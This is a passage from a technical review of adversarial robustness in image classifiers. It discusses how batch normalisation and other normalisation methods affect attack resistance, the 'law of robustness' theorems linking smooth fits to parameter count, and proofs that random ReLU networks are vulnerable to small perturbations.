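Several results from Galloway and colleagues also fit this explanation poorly. If exponential gradient growth were the cause, the harm should increase steeply with depth. In a second series of VGG networks, which trained for longer, batch normalisation lowered PGD accuracy by 15.0 points at 8 layers, 9.9 at 11 and 11.8 at 13 (same l-infinity budget, about 2/255). Accuracy was between 28% and 30% for the batch-normalised networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers. In the MNIST perceptron, a single normalisation layer greatly reduced robustness, although there was no stack of such layers for gradients to grow through.

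The batch-size experiment also makes it harder to attribute the vulnerability to exploding gradients. Larger batches let deeper networks train, which suggests that gradients grow more slowly, but larger batches also made the shallower networks less robust. Exploding gradients are probably a better explanation for the training failure of very deep batch-normalised networks than for the vulnerability of shallow ones.

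### Predictive but fragile features

Benz and colleagues argue that batch normalisation helps a network learn features that predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to reverse. They take their definitions from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. With labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image, and fragile otherwise.

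The linear score from the earlier FGSM example, with 784 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, can be such a feature. If its average y·f(x) is 0.5, an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 can lower the average by 0.784, to −0.284 (ignoring clipping), so the feature is useful but fragile.

To measure the shift towards fragile features separately from accuracy, Benz and colleagues compare the direction of the loss gradient g at an image with its direction nearby:

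average of g(x) · g(x + ν) / ( ‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x + ν)‖ ),

where ν is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They call this local input gradient similarity. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and near 0 if the two directions are unrelated.

In an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the similarity fell during ordinary training and was much lower throughout with batch normalisation. Adding a training loss term that rewards high similarity improved robust accuracy considerably. Greater width raised the similarity slightly and greater depth lowered it slightly, but batch normalisation had by far the largest effect of the factors tested.

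However, the measure is a poor stand-in for robustness. A two-class linear classifier has a similarity of exactly 1, because its gradient has the same direction everywhere, even if it relies entirely on the fragile feature above. A low value means the loss surface is curved, which also makes FGSM less effective.

In a more direct test, Benz and colleagues used images whose robust and fragile features indicated different classes. They labelled each image with the class its fragile features indicated and tracked the network's predictions. With batch normalisation, the network first learned the robust features, and within a few epochs its predictions matched them about 80% of the time. It then dropped most of them in favour of the fragile ones. Without batch normalisation, the network kept following the robust features, even though they gave the wrong label.

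On another set, where only fragile features matched the labels, the batch-normalised network began to learn after about 25 epochs, while the network without batch normalisation never did better than guessing. These experiments are the best support for the explanation, but the fragile features came from one trained 50-layer residual network. If that network used batch normalisation, as such networks normally do, its fragile features may be unusually easy for other batch-normalised networks to learn.

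### Other ways to normalise

If the harm came from mixing information across a batch, methods that normalise each image separately should avoid it. Three such methods differ in which channels of an image share a mean and variance. Instance normalisation computes them for each channel, layer normalisation for all channels together, and group normalisation for groups of channels. Benz and colleagues tested all three on CIFAR-10 using 20-step PGD with an l2 budget of 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

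| Network | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 11 layers | 51.30% | 39.31% | 31.38% | 42.41% | 39.43% |
| VGG, 16 layers | 34.02% | 28.61% | 13.44% | 28.92% | 26.73% |
| Residual, 50 layers | 29.24% | 9.15% | 10.80% | 7.24% | 6.43% |

Every normalisation method lowered robust accuracy in every network, so the harm doesn't depend on normalising over a batch. The results also complicate the fragile-features account. If normalisation only helped networks learn additional predictive features, clean accuracy should rise, but instance normalisation lowered it in both VGG networks, from 90.06% to 88.42% in the smaller one. Benz and colleagues suggest that instance normalisation removes information about style, such as colour, which an attacker would find hard to change.

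One possible mechanism connects fragile features with the rescaling of gradients. Suppose one hidden unit has a standard deviation of 1 across images and another has 0.1. Without normalisation, the next layer needs a weight ten times as large to use the second unit as much as the first, and weight decay discourages large weights. Batch normalisation gives both units the same spread, so the next layer can use the second as easily as the first. An attack that shifts both units by 0.1 before normalisation moves the first by a tenth of a standard deviation and the second by a full standard deviation.

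This explanation is conjecture, and it can't be complete. Layer normalisation reduced robustness about as much as batch normalisation did, but it divides all of an image's units by the same number, so it doesn't strengthen weak units relative to strong ones.

### Stored averages and attacked images

A third explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the averages the layer stores during training. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, observed that attacked images shift the inputs to the normalisation layers, so averages from clean images no longer fit. They replaced the stored averages with the mean and variance of the test batch, which contained 128 attacked images, without retraining the networks.

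| Data and PGD budget | Averages used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.2 | Stored | 99.2% | 7.7% |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.2 | Test batch | 99.1% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.02 | Stored | 92.1% | 23.1% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.02 | Test batch | 87.2% | 46.6% |

Their description of the attack implies pixel values from 0 to 1, which would make the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.02 about 5 levels out of 255. An accuracy of 23.1% is surprisingly high for an ordinarily trained residual network at that budget. Benz and colleagues' 50-layer network with batch normalisation kept only 36.37% accuracy at a budget of one level. Either the 0.02 budget was applied to standardised inputs or the attack that left 23.1% accuracy was weak.

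It is also doubtful that the gain is real robustness. Awais and colleagues don't say whether the attacker's gradients accounted for the test-batch averages. If the attacker computed the perturbations with stored averages but the network used test-batch averages, the attack was a transfer attack, which is easier to resist.

Even an attacker who knows about the averages is at a disadvantage in this test, because the test attacks every image in the batch at once. If the attack raises the input of some unit by s in all 128 images, the batch mean also rises by s, and subtracting it removes the whole shift. If the attacker changes only one image, as a real attacker could, the mean rises by s/128 and more than 99% of the shift remains. Testing one attacked image in an otherwise clean batch, with gradients computed through the batch averages, would show how much of the gain remains.

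In a later experiment, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022, *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*) updated the stored averages of an ordinarily trained 20-layer residual network by passing attacked CIFAR-10 images through it. All other values stayed fixed. The update didn't hamper the attack, since the network's output for one image again didn't depend on the rest of the batch. Under AutoAttack at l-infinity 8/255 (pixels from 0 to 1), robust accuracy was 0.2% before the update and between 0.1% and 0.4% after it. The update didn't improve robust accuracy at smaller budgets either.

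Averages that fit attacked images are therefore not enough to make a network robust. Layer normalisation and group normalisation also do harm, although neither stores any averages, which suggests that stored averages don't fully explain the vulnerability. However, Awais and colleagues found that a network with layer normalisation was more robust than one with batch normalisation (30.1% against 23.8% under PGD at the same CIFAR-10 budget). That result fits their explanation, but the two methods also differ during training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the stored averages.

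They then proposed RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range of values in the batch instead of the standard deviation. It raised the 20-layer network's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 22% to 70%. The same doubt applies to this result, because RobustNorm takes its range from the test batch, even in the version that stores the mean.

### Clean and attacked images in one network

All of these experiments on the harm from batch normalisation used ordinary rather than adversarial training. When Benz and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network only on attacked CIFAR-10 images, batch normalisation affected neither its robust accuracy nor its gradient similarity. They trained against PGD at an l2 budget of 0.5 and tested at 0.25, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They argue that adversarial training already discourages fragile features, so batch normalisation has little further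 effect. If the same holds for wide residual networks at l-infinity 8/255, batch normalisation is unlikely to have distorted the width comparisons that used plain PGD training.

Training on a mixture of clean and attacked images raises a different problem, because the two kinds have different averages inside the network. Suppose a unit's input has a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, with a variance of 1 for both. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 0.5 and the variance 1.25. After normalisation, clean images average −0.45 and attacked images +0.45, so neither group has the mean of zero that the layer is meant to provide. TRADES also uses the network's output on both kinds of image, so the same problem could arise there.

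In 2020, Xie and Yuille proposed training networks with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images but shared convolutional weights. At test time, however, the network receives images without any indication of whether they are clean or attacked.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, measured the loss in accuracy from choosing the wrong set of batch normalisation layers. They used ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. With the layers for clean images, a 26-layer residual network had 69.71% clean accuracy and no robustness to Auto-PGD. Blending the two sets, with a weight of 0.9 on the layers for attacked images, gave 57.08% clean accuracy and 6.27% robust accuracy.

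Their own method, NoFrost, removes batch normalisation and trains on clean and attacked images with equal weight. It standardises each layer's weights instead of its signals to keep training stable. The table compares NoFrost with a batch-normalised network trained on the same mixture. AutoAttack here means only its two Auto-PGD attacks.

| Network | Normalisation | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
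|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 layers | Batch | 52.65% | 10.55% | 3.78% |
| 26 layers | None (NoFrost) | 70.13% | 12.24% | 5.04% |
| 50 layers | Batch | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| 50 layers | None (NoFrost) | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

Removing batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by 15 to 17 points, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1 to 3 points. Plain PGD overestimated the robust gain in the larger network, which suggests that this network's gradients are harder for an attack to use. The same network kept 36.11% accuracy under a version of PGD with momentum, far more than under plain PGD.

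Mixed averages may not be the main reason for the gain in clean accuracy. Instance normalisation also avoids them, because it treats each image separately, but in the 26-layer network it raised clean accuracy by only 4 points and accuracy under PGD by half a point. Standardising the weights may account for part of NoFrost's advantage. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments only on ImageNet, so the effect could be much larger or smaller on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

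### Tuning only the normalisation layers

Walter and colleagues also asked how much robustness a network can gain if adversarial training changes only its normalisation layers. These layers' learned parameters, γ and β, made up 0.15% of the parameters in their 20-layer network. The figures below are for AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at l-infinity 8/255.

| What adversarial training changes | Starting point | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
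|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary training | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| γ and β | Ordinary training | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| γ, β and stored averages | Ordinary training | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| γ, β and stored averages | Random weights | 56.7% | 2.0% |
| Everything | Random weights | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Changing the parameters and the averages together recovered about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, although every convolutional filter came from ordinary training. In most layers, normalisation multiplied its input by a smaller factor on average. Walter and colleagues interpret this as the network turning off some of its fragile features.

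Random filters gave almost no robustness, so ordinary training must produce some features useful under attack. Also retraining the first convolutional layer and the final layer raised robust accuracy only to 31.8%. The remaining gap of about ten points suggests that full adversarial training also produces features that ordinary training does not.

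## Theorems that tie smooth fitting to the number of parameters

In most of the experiments so far, wider networks were somewhat harder to attack. Since 2020, several theorists have tried to prove that a small network that fits noisy data must change its output abruptly between nearby inputs. Their results show that a smooth fit requires many parameters, but not that training a wide network produces one, or that a network without a smooth fit is easy to attack.

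### A conjecture about two-layer networks

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of k units and a single output. Their data are n random points on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each with a random label of −1 or +1. The labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. About n/d hidden units are enough for that. The conjecture is that any such network f that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least

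Lip(f) ≥ c · √(n/k),

where c is a fixed constant. With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, about 100 units can fit the labels, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order 10. Bringing it down to order 1 takes about 10,000 units, one for each point.

With one unit per point, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

f(x) = Σᵢ 10 yᵢ · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9).

Random points in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so each unit is active only near its own point xᵢ, where it contributes exactly yᵢ. No two units are active at once, so the slope never exceeds 10.

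Bubeck and colleagues also trained networks on such data and recorded the largest gradient at randomly drawn points. As d grew, this gradient stayed roughly constant in networks with n units and rose in proportion to √d in networks with 10n/d units, as the conjecture implies.

They proved only special cases, such as n close to d. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) settled the case of bounded weights. A recent preprint, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026), reports a proof, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU networks with weights of any size. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface, and units with different surfaces cannot cancel each other's bends. A smooth function therefore has only small bends, however large the weights are. The conjecture is still open for most other activation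 functions.

### The general theorem

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, extended the idea to almost any class of functions with p parameters, including deep networks. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, meaning their average variance once the input is known. If a function's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − η, then with high probability

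Lip(f) ≳ (η/σ) · √(nd/p),

where ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. The Lipschitz constant is for the l2 norm. A two-layer network with k units has about kd parameters, which gives √(n/k) again.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The first is that the labels contain some noise and the function fits the training data closely enough to have memorised part of that noise. Without noise, the true rule could be smooth and simple enough for a small network to represent.

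The second assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. A function with a small Lipschitz constant L must take nearly the same value on nearly all of them:

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ).

High-dimensional Gaussian data and points on a sphere satisfy this condition, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. The data may also be a mixture of several such distributions, for example one per class.

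The third assumption is that a small change to the parameters changes the output only slightly, and that no parameter is extremely large. If a parameter could have any size and precision, its digits could store an unlimited amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks that violate the bound by using huge weights.

Each weight in a convolutional filter counts once, however many positions the filter is applied to. If training leaves only s non-zero weights, s replaces p in the bound, apart from a logarithmic factor, so pruning a large network does not avoid the bound. For a network with D layers, the general bound weakens to √(nd/(Dp)), but depth has almost no effect if the product of the layers' spectral norms stays moderate.

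### Why the bound holds

Suppose the labels are −1 and +1, and a single function f is chosen before anyone has seen the data. If the average output of f is zero or less, its output on an example labelled +1 must be at least 1 above that average to fit the label. By isoperimetry, the probability of this is at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. With d = 784 and L = 7, that is e⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million. The examples are independent and about half are labelled +1, so the probability of fitting all n of them is roughly exp(−nd/L²). If the average output is above zero, the same argument applies to the examples labelled −1.

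A network can choose among many functions after seeing the data, so the next step is to count them. If each of the p parameters can take r values, there are rᵖ functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most

rᵖ · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(p log r − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless p log r is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/(p log r)). Rounding each real-valued parameter to one of r values has little effect on the argument, because the output stays almost unchanged under the third assumption.

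The full proof also covers approximate fits. A function whose training error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise in the labels, and a smooth function chosen in advance is very unlikely to do so.

The bound is close to the best possible. Placing a small smooth bump of the right height at each training point fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, and storing the positions and heights takes n(d + 1) numbers. Li and Li's construction for memorising the region around each training image needs a similar number of parameters.

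### The arithmetic for MNIST

With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. The table gives √(nd/p) for d = 784 and for two smaller values of d.

| Parameters p | d = 784 | d = 150 | d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 22 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 10⁶ | 7 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 10⁷ | 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 4.7 × 10⁷ | 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Doubling the width of an already wide perceptron roughly quadruples its parameters and so halves these values.

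The smaller dimensions matter because MNIST digits do not vary freely in 784 directions. Pixels near the border are almost always black, and neighbouring pixels tend to change together. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST slightly above 10. They hope that their theorem holds with the effective dimension in place of the pixel count, and can prove this for some smooth curved surfaces. The spread of the data also matters, because a d-dimensional sphere of radius r < 1 behaves as if it had dimension d/r², so a 15-dimensional sphere of radius 0.5 behaves as if it had dimension 60.

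These values show only how the bound scales. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the constant in one version of the original theorem as η/(512√c). Even if η and c are both 1 and the logarithm is ignored, the bound at 10⁵ parameters is 22/512, or 0.04. This is too small to be informative, because any function that outputs −1 and +1 at two inputs no more than 2 apart already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. With this constant included, the bound exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than about 180 parameters.

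The theorem also requires many examples. If each digit class is one component of the mixture, nη² has to be above 400,000, which is impossible for MNIST because n = 60,000 and η is below 1. Sharper proofs might reduce these constants. With the current constants, the theorem proves nothing about an MNIST network of realistic size, so anyone applying it to one is relying only on the scaling.

### Comparison with the MNIST capacity curve

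Bubeck and Sellke compared the scaling with the PGD-trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they called "highly speculative". The networks' robust test accuracy at l-infinity 0.3 (pixels from 0 to 1) jumps from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension d between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 and 10 million. Bubeck and Sellke considered this far closer to the observed parameter counts than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, which they put on the order of 10,000 parameters.

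They also listed several mismatches. The theorem concerns training error and an l2 Lipschitz constant, whereas the curve shows test accuracy under an l-infinity attack. MNIST also has no obvious label noise, so they tentatively set the noise level at a couple of per cent, the error of a reasonably good ordinary network.

The comparison is also too flexible to count as a test. At 200,000 parameters and an effective dimension of 15, the expression is 2.1, so a jump at well under nd parameters is compatible with the scaling if a Lipschitz constant of 2 is smooth enough. The jump may not mark a capacity limit, because Ding and colleagues' narrowest network learned to resist the same attack with about 50,000 parameters. Where the jump occurs therefore depends partly on how the networks are trained.

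### From a lower bound to a trained network

The theorem rules out small, smooth networks that fit noisy data, but it does not determine which fit a large network will reach. A network with 50 million parameters can still have a huge Lipschitz constant, because the theorem sets no upper limit on it. In Khromov and Singh's measurements, the estimated constant rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit their training data.

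Von Berg and colleagues report that Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli showed in 2023 that extra parameters are sufficient for very wide networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, but not for random-features models, which train only the last layer.

A small Lipschitz constant isn't necessary for robustness at a given budget either. Suppose one class lies at x = −1 and the other at x = +1, and the output rises from −1 to +1 between x = −0.005 and x = 0.005. The Lipschitz constant is 200, but an attacker has to move an input by almost 1 to change the predicted class, because the steep part is far from the data.

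Robustness also depends on the attack budget. A function with Lipschitz constant L that fits its labels exactly is safe within a distance of 1/L of every training image. An MNIST digit has an l2 length of about 9 on pixels from 0 to 1, so a constant of 22 in the theorem's units guarantees safety up to an l2 budget of about 0.4, and a constant of 7 up to about 1.3. Even taken at face value, the scaling allows a network with a million parameters to withstand most of the l2 budgets that Gupta and colleagues used for their MNIST perceptrons.

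A network can also avoid the bound by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping could do this, and they see Rice, Wong and Kolter's results on robust overfitting as confirmation.

Borji found that larger ordinarily trained networks are usually more robust, and presented this as support for the law. The finding is compatible with the law but adds little evidence for it, because the experiment does not test the theorem. He measured accuracy on attacked test images, not Lipschitz constants at a matched training error below a known noise level, and he did not check whether the effect followed √(nd/p). Better clean accuracy in larger networks explains part of his trend, and would do so even if the theorem were false. The random-label experiment by Bubeck and colleagues is a closer test, because its data satisfy the assumptions and it estimates the quantity in the conjecture.

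### A version for classifiers

Since rescaling a classifier's scores changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions, von Berg and colleagues use class stability instead, the average l2 distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. Let R* be the lowest true error rate of any classifier in the class. If a classifier's error rate on the training data is at most R* − η, they prove that, up to constants,

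S(f) ≲ (1/η) · √(p/(nd)),

as long as this is larger than a second term of order 1/√d. Here S(f) is class stability and p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. With about as many parameters as examples, stability is at most of order 1/√d. Stability of order 1 needs about nd parameters. The steep function in the example above no longer causes a problem, since only the position of the decision boundary matters.

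The theorem requires a finite number of classifiers. Networks on a computer meet this condition because p parameters of 32 bits can take at most 2³²ᵖ combinations, whose natural logarithm is about 22p. This weakens the bound by a factor of 4.7. For real-valued parameters, von Berg and colleagues instead bound the average score margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which they call normalised co-stability. Normalised co-stability never exceeds class stability, so an upper bound on it is not an upper bound on class stability.

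MNIST again does not fit the formal conditions well. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, η must be above 0.022, so even the best classifier in the class would get more than 2.2% of digits wrong. Ordinary MNIST networks do better than that. The condition is easy to meet on CIFAR-10, where the perceptrons in their experiments reached about 50% test accuracy.

### Class stability at widths up to 16,384

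To test the prediction, von Berg and colleagues trained perceptrons with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All the perceptrons used batch normalisation. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, so that differences in stability could not come from large differences in fit. They excluded the narrowest eight-layer perceptron on CIFAR-10, which had not reached 99% after 400 epochs. They ran each setting with five random seeds.

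They extended the eight-layer MNIST series to width 16,384. The layer sizes imply about 216,000 weights at width 128, 31 million at 2,048 and 1.9 billion at 16,384. The parameter count passes nd at a width of about 2,500, so only the extended series includes networks larger than the size the theorem associates with stability of order 1.

In another MNIST series, networks of every width trained for seven epochs, long enough for all to reach 99%, so differences in training length cannot confound the comparison.

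Class stability increased with width on both datasets and then levelled off. Von Berg and colleagues expect a plateau because even the best classifier has a finite average distance to its boundary. In a test on synthetic Gaussian data, stability followed the same pattern when the data were tightly concentrated, but fell again at large widths when the data were more spread out. This suggests that the isoperimetry assumption matters in practice.

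Von Berg and colleagues measured the distances with several l2 attacks, including PGD and DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The attacks used budgets from 0.01 to 2.0, apparently with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each test image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction, or 2.0 if every attack failed. More than 90% of attacks succeeded at every network size, and the failures occurred mainly in the largest networks.

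They describe the resulting averages as conservative lower bounds, because an image with no adversarial example within 2.0 has a true distance of more than 2.0. This is correct only if the attacks missed nothing. If the attacks miss an adversarial example at a distance of 1.0, the recorded value of 2.0 is twice the true one. If this happened on 10% of images, the average would be 0.1 too high, and failures at that rate could never raise it by more than 0.2. Successful attacks can also overestimate the distance.

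If the images recorded at 2.0 really are safe within that distance, the cap hides part of the gain in the widest networks and may create some of the plateau in the width curve. If the attacks missed adversarial examples, part of the gain is false. Lee and Chandrakasan found that plain gradient attacks fail more often on wide networks, so missed examples are a serious possibility. Near-zero loss is less of a concern for DeepFool because it works on differences between scores. A gradient-free attack on these images would help settle whether they are safe.

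The problem is worse for another group of MNIST networks, which use a step function instead of ReLU. The step function's slope is zero wherever the slope is defined, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow unless the attacker substitutes a smoother function. Stability also rose with width in these networks, but if the attack used no such substitute, the measured distances would be weak evidence of stability.

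Because class stability includes misclassified images, about half of the test distances for the CIFAR-10 perceptrons measure how hard it is to change a wrong answer.

### The link to robust generalisation

The theorems above concern how smoothly a network can fit its training data, but attackers usually target new images. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the two are related. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards connecting them for squared loss and l2 attacks of radius ρ.

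An attack can move the output of a function with Lipschitz constant L by at most Lρ. If its mean squared error on clean training data is R, its error on attacked training data is therefore at most (√R + Lρ)². On new data the error cannot be lower than the noise σ², with or without an attack. The gap between test and training error under attack is then at least

σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.09 and the gap is at least 0.16, so a smooth function that has memorised noise looks more robust on its training data than on new data.

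More and colleagues then ask how large L must be for a function to fit below the noise level. For the class of all bounded functions with Lipschitz constant L, the answer is of order n^(1/d). Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) had earlier obtained the same order for arbitrary bounded data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. For MNIST with d = 784, n^(1/d) is 1.01, so adding examples hardly changes the requirement. With an effective dimension of 15, it is 2.1.

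For functions with a small error under attack, the bound on L also depends on the attack radius. This bound applies only if η exceeds a constant times n^(−1/d), plus smaller terms. For MNIST, d = 784 and n^(−1/d) is 0.99. Since η is below 1, the bound cannot apply to MNIST unless that constant is small. More and colleagues did not test the bounds in experiments. They note that the second bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters, so it gives no reason to expect a wider network to have a smaller gap between training and test error under attack.

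## Theorems in which wide networks stay vulnerable

The law of robustness sets a minimum size for a smooth fit to noisy labels. Other theorems describe networks that an attacker can fool at almost any width, or that become easier to fool as they grow. The simplest concern networks with random, untrained weights. For trained networks, the effect of width depends on the starting weights, the training method and the norm of the attack.

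### A random network with one hidden layer

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that for most such networks an attacker can flip the sign of the output by moving an input x with d values a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

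A network with one hidden layer shows where this distance comes from. Let

f(x) = m^(−1/2) Σ_j a_j · ReLU(w_j·x),

where m is the width, each a_j is +1 or −1 at random, and each of the d entries of w_j is Gaussian with variance 1/d. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The input has length √d, so a typical entry has size 1.

Each w_j·x is then a standard Gaussian variable with a mean square of 1. ReLU zeroes the negative half, which halves the mean square, and the random signs make the cross terms between units average to zero, so the mean of f(x)² is 1/2. The gradient is m^(−1/2) times the sum of a_j·w_j over the active units. Each w_j has a mean squared length of 1 and half the units are active, so the mean squared length of the gradient is also 1/2. The typical output and gradient length are therefore both about 0.71, and neither depends on m.

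If f is close to linear near x, a step of length 1 against the gradient takes a typical output to zero, and a slightly longer step flips its sign. With d = 784, the input has length 28, so the step is less than 4% of that length. The output is roughly Gaussian across random networks, so a step of length 2 is enough in about 95% of them. An l-infinity attacker typically needs to change each entry by only about 0.045.

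The linear approximation works because few units switch during the step. Moving a distance of 1 at right angles to x rotates the input by 1/28 of a radian, which switches about 1.1% of the units and changes the gradient by about 15% of its length. This calculation assumes a direction chosen independently of the weights, but an attacker uses the weights to choose it, so a proof has to bound the change in the gradient for every direction at once.

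Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) gave such a proof in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. For ReLU networks with input dimension d, their theorem covers widths from about d·log²d to about exp(d^0.24), which includes networks far wider than the input. However, the theorem concerns very large d. At d = 784, if its unspecified constants are all 1, no width satisfies both bounds.

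The experiments cover more practical sizes, using 100 random networks for each setting and 100 inputs for each network. With one hidden layer, a single gradient step flipped the sign of every output once d and the width were both above 50. The required step size and the gradient length stayed roughly constant as the width grew.

For ReLU, Bubeck and colleagues note that the attacker could replace the gradient at x with the direction Σ_j a_j·w_j, which is the same for every input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for two-layer networks with a wider range of activation functions.

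### More layers

In a network with several layers, the gradient could vanish as it passes through them, which would hinder an attacker. Daniely and Schacham ruled this out for networks whose layers get progressively narrower. They showed that each layer's weight matrix, even without the columns for switched-off units, maps the unit ball onto a set that contains a ball of some fixed radius c. With t layers, the gradient therefore has length at least c^t everywhere near the input. The output's initial magnitude is at most about √(ln d), so following the gradient for a distance of √(ln d)/c^t changes the output's sign.

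The argument holds for any input distribution. The vulnerability comes from the network and exists even if another classifier would be robust on the same data.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers get narrower with depth. Their theorem allows any fixed depth, provided the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. The proof again shows that the network is nearly linear around x. At each depth, the narrowest layer up to that point matters most, because it limits how many directions a ball of inputs can fill in later layers.

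No real network is wide enough to meet the proof's conditions. The narrowest layer must have at least (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width (or d, if that is larger) and C is a constant. For one hidden layer and d = 784, with C = 1, that is about 10¹⁹⁸ units. Bubeck and colleagues' experiments on random networks with up to six hidden layers are better evidence at realistic sizes. A single step flipped all the signs in those networks too, once d and the width were large enough.

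Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the depth grows as a power of d, a random network's output can be almost constant, so it has no adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies convolutional networks, for which Daniely and Schacham had only conjectured a similar vulnerability.

### What training could change

The distance from an image to an error is roughly the margin divided by the size of the gradient. Nothing in a random network makes its score for a particular image large, but training raises the margins of the images it uses. Training also makes the weights depend on the data, whereas the theorems assume that the input is fixed before the weights are drawn. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

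In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to separate even MNIST digits from odd ones. They rescaled the images to a length of 28, so a distance of 1 corresponds to about 0.33 on pixels from 0 to 1. For most of 1,000 examples, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units, which is still short but somewhat farther than the distance of about 1 in the random case.

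The experiment used a single width, so it can't show whether training helps wide networks more. But in the calculation for random networks, the distance to an error is the same at every width before training, so any advantage of a wide network has to come from training.

### Average sensitivity in lazily trained networks

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked in *Robustness in deep learning* how width affects fully connected ReLU networks in two training regimes. In lazy training, the setting of neural tangent kernel theory, the weights barely move from their starting values, while in non-lazy training they move a lot.

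Their measure is a linear approximation of the average change in the network's output when random noise of l2 length up to ε is added to the input. They call it perturbation stability, but a larger value means a less stable network, so "average sensitivity" is a clearer name. With one output and 784 inputs, random noise has about 1/35 the effect of the worst perturbation of the same length. The measure is still proportional to the average gradient length, which is relevant to l2 attacks, but it ignores the margin.

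For lazy training with He initialisation, a standard choice for ReLU networks, they bound the average sensitivity divided by ε, up to constants, by

√(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

where L is the number of layers, m the width and o the number of outputs. Because the weights stay close to their starting values, standard results about random starting weights are enough for the proof.

The first term rises with width up to m = L³/2 and then falls towards zero, leaving only a constant for wide networks. For a ten-layer network on MNIST, ignoring constants, the bound is 4.6 at width 16, 15.4 at width 500, 0.65 at width 5,000 and 0.11 at width 16,384. Wu and colleagues' bound for the same regime keeps growing as √m. Both bounds can be true, but the one that levels off is more informative about the average response to noise.

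The effect of depth depends on the starting weights. With He initialisation, the bound grows as a power of L. With LeCun initialisation, which uses smaller weights, it shrinks by a factor of √2 with each added layer. This smaller bound does not make the network more robust, because before training the scores shrink in the same way, so the nearest error is no farther away.

For non-lazy training, Zhu and colleagues bounded the sensitivity of two-layer networks that start from tiny weights, and the bound falls steadily as width grows. The theorem covers only the early part of training and needs a width much larger than the square of the number of training examples. For MNIST, that square is 3.6 billion. A network that has just left near-zero weights probably also has near-zero scores, so its low sensitivity is a poor guide to how large a perturbation must be to cause an error.

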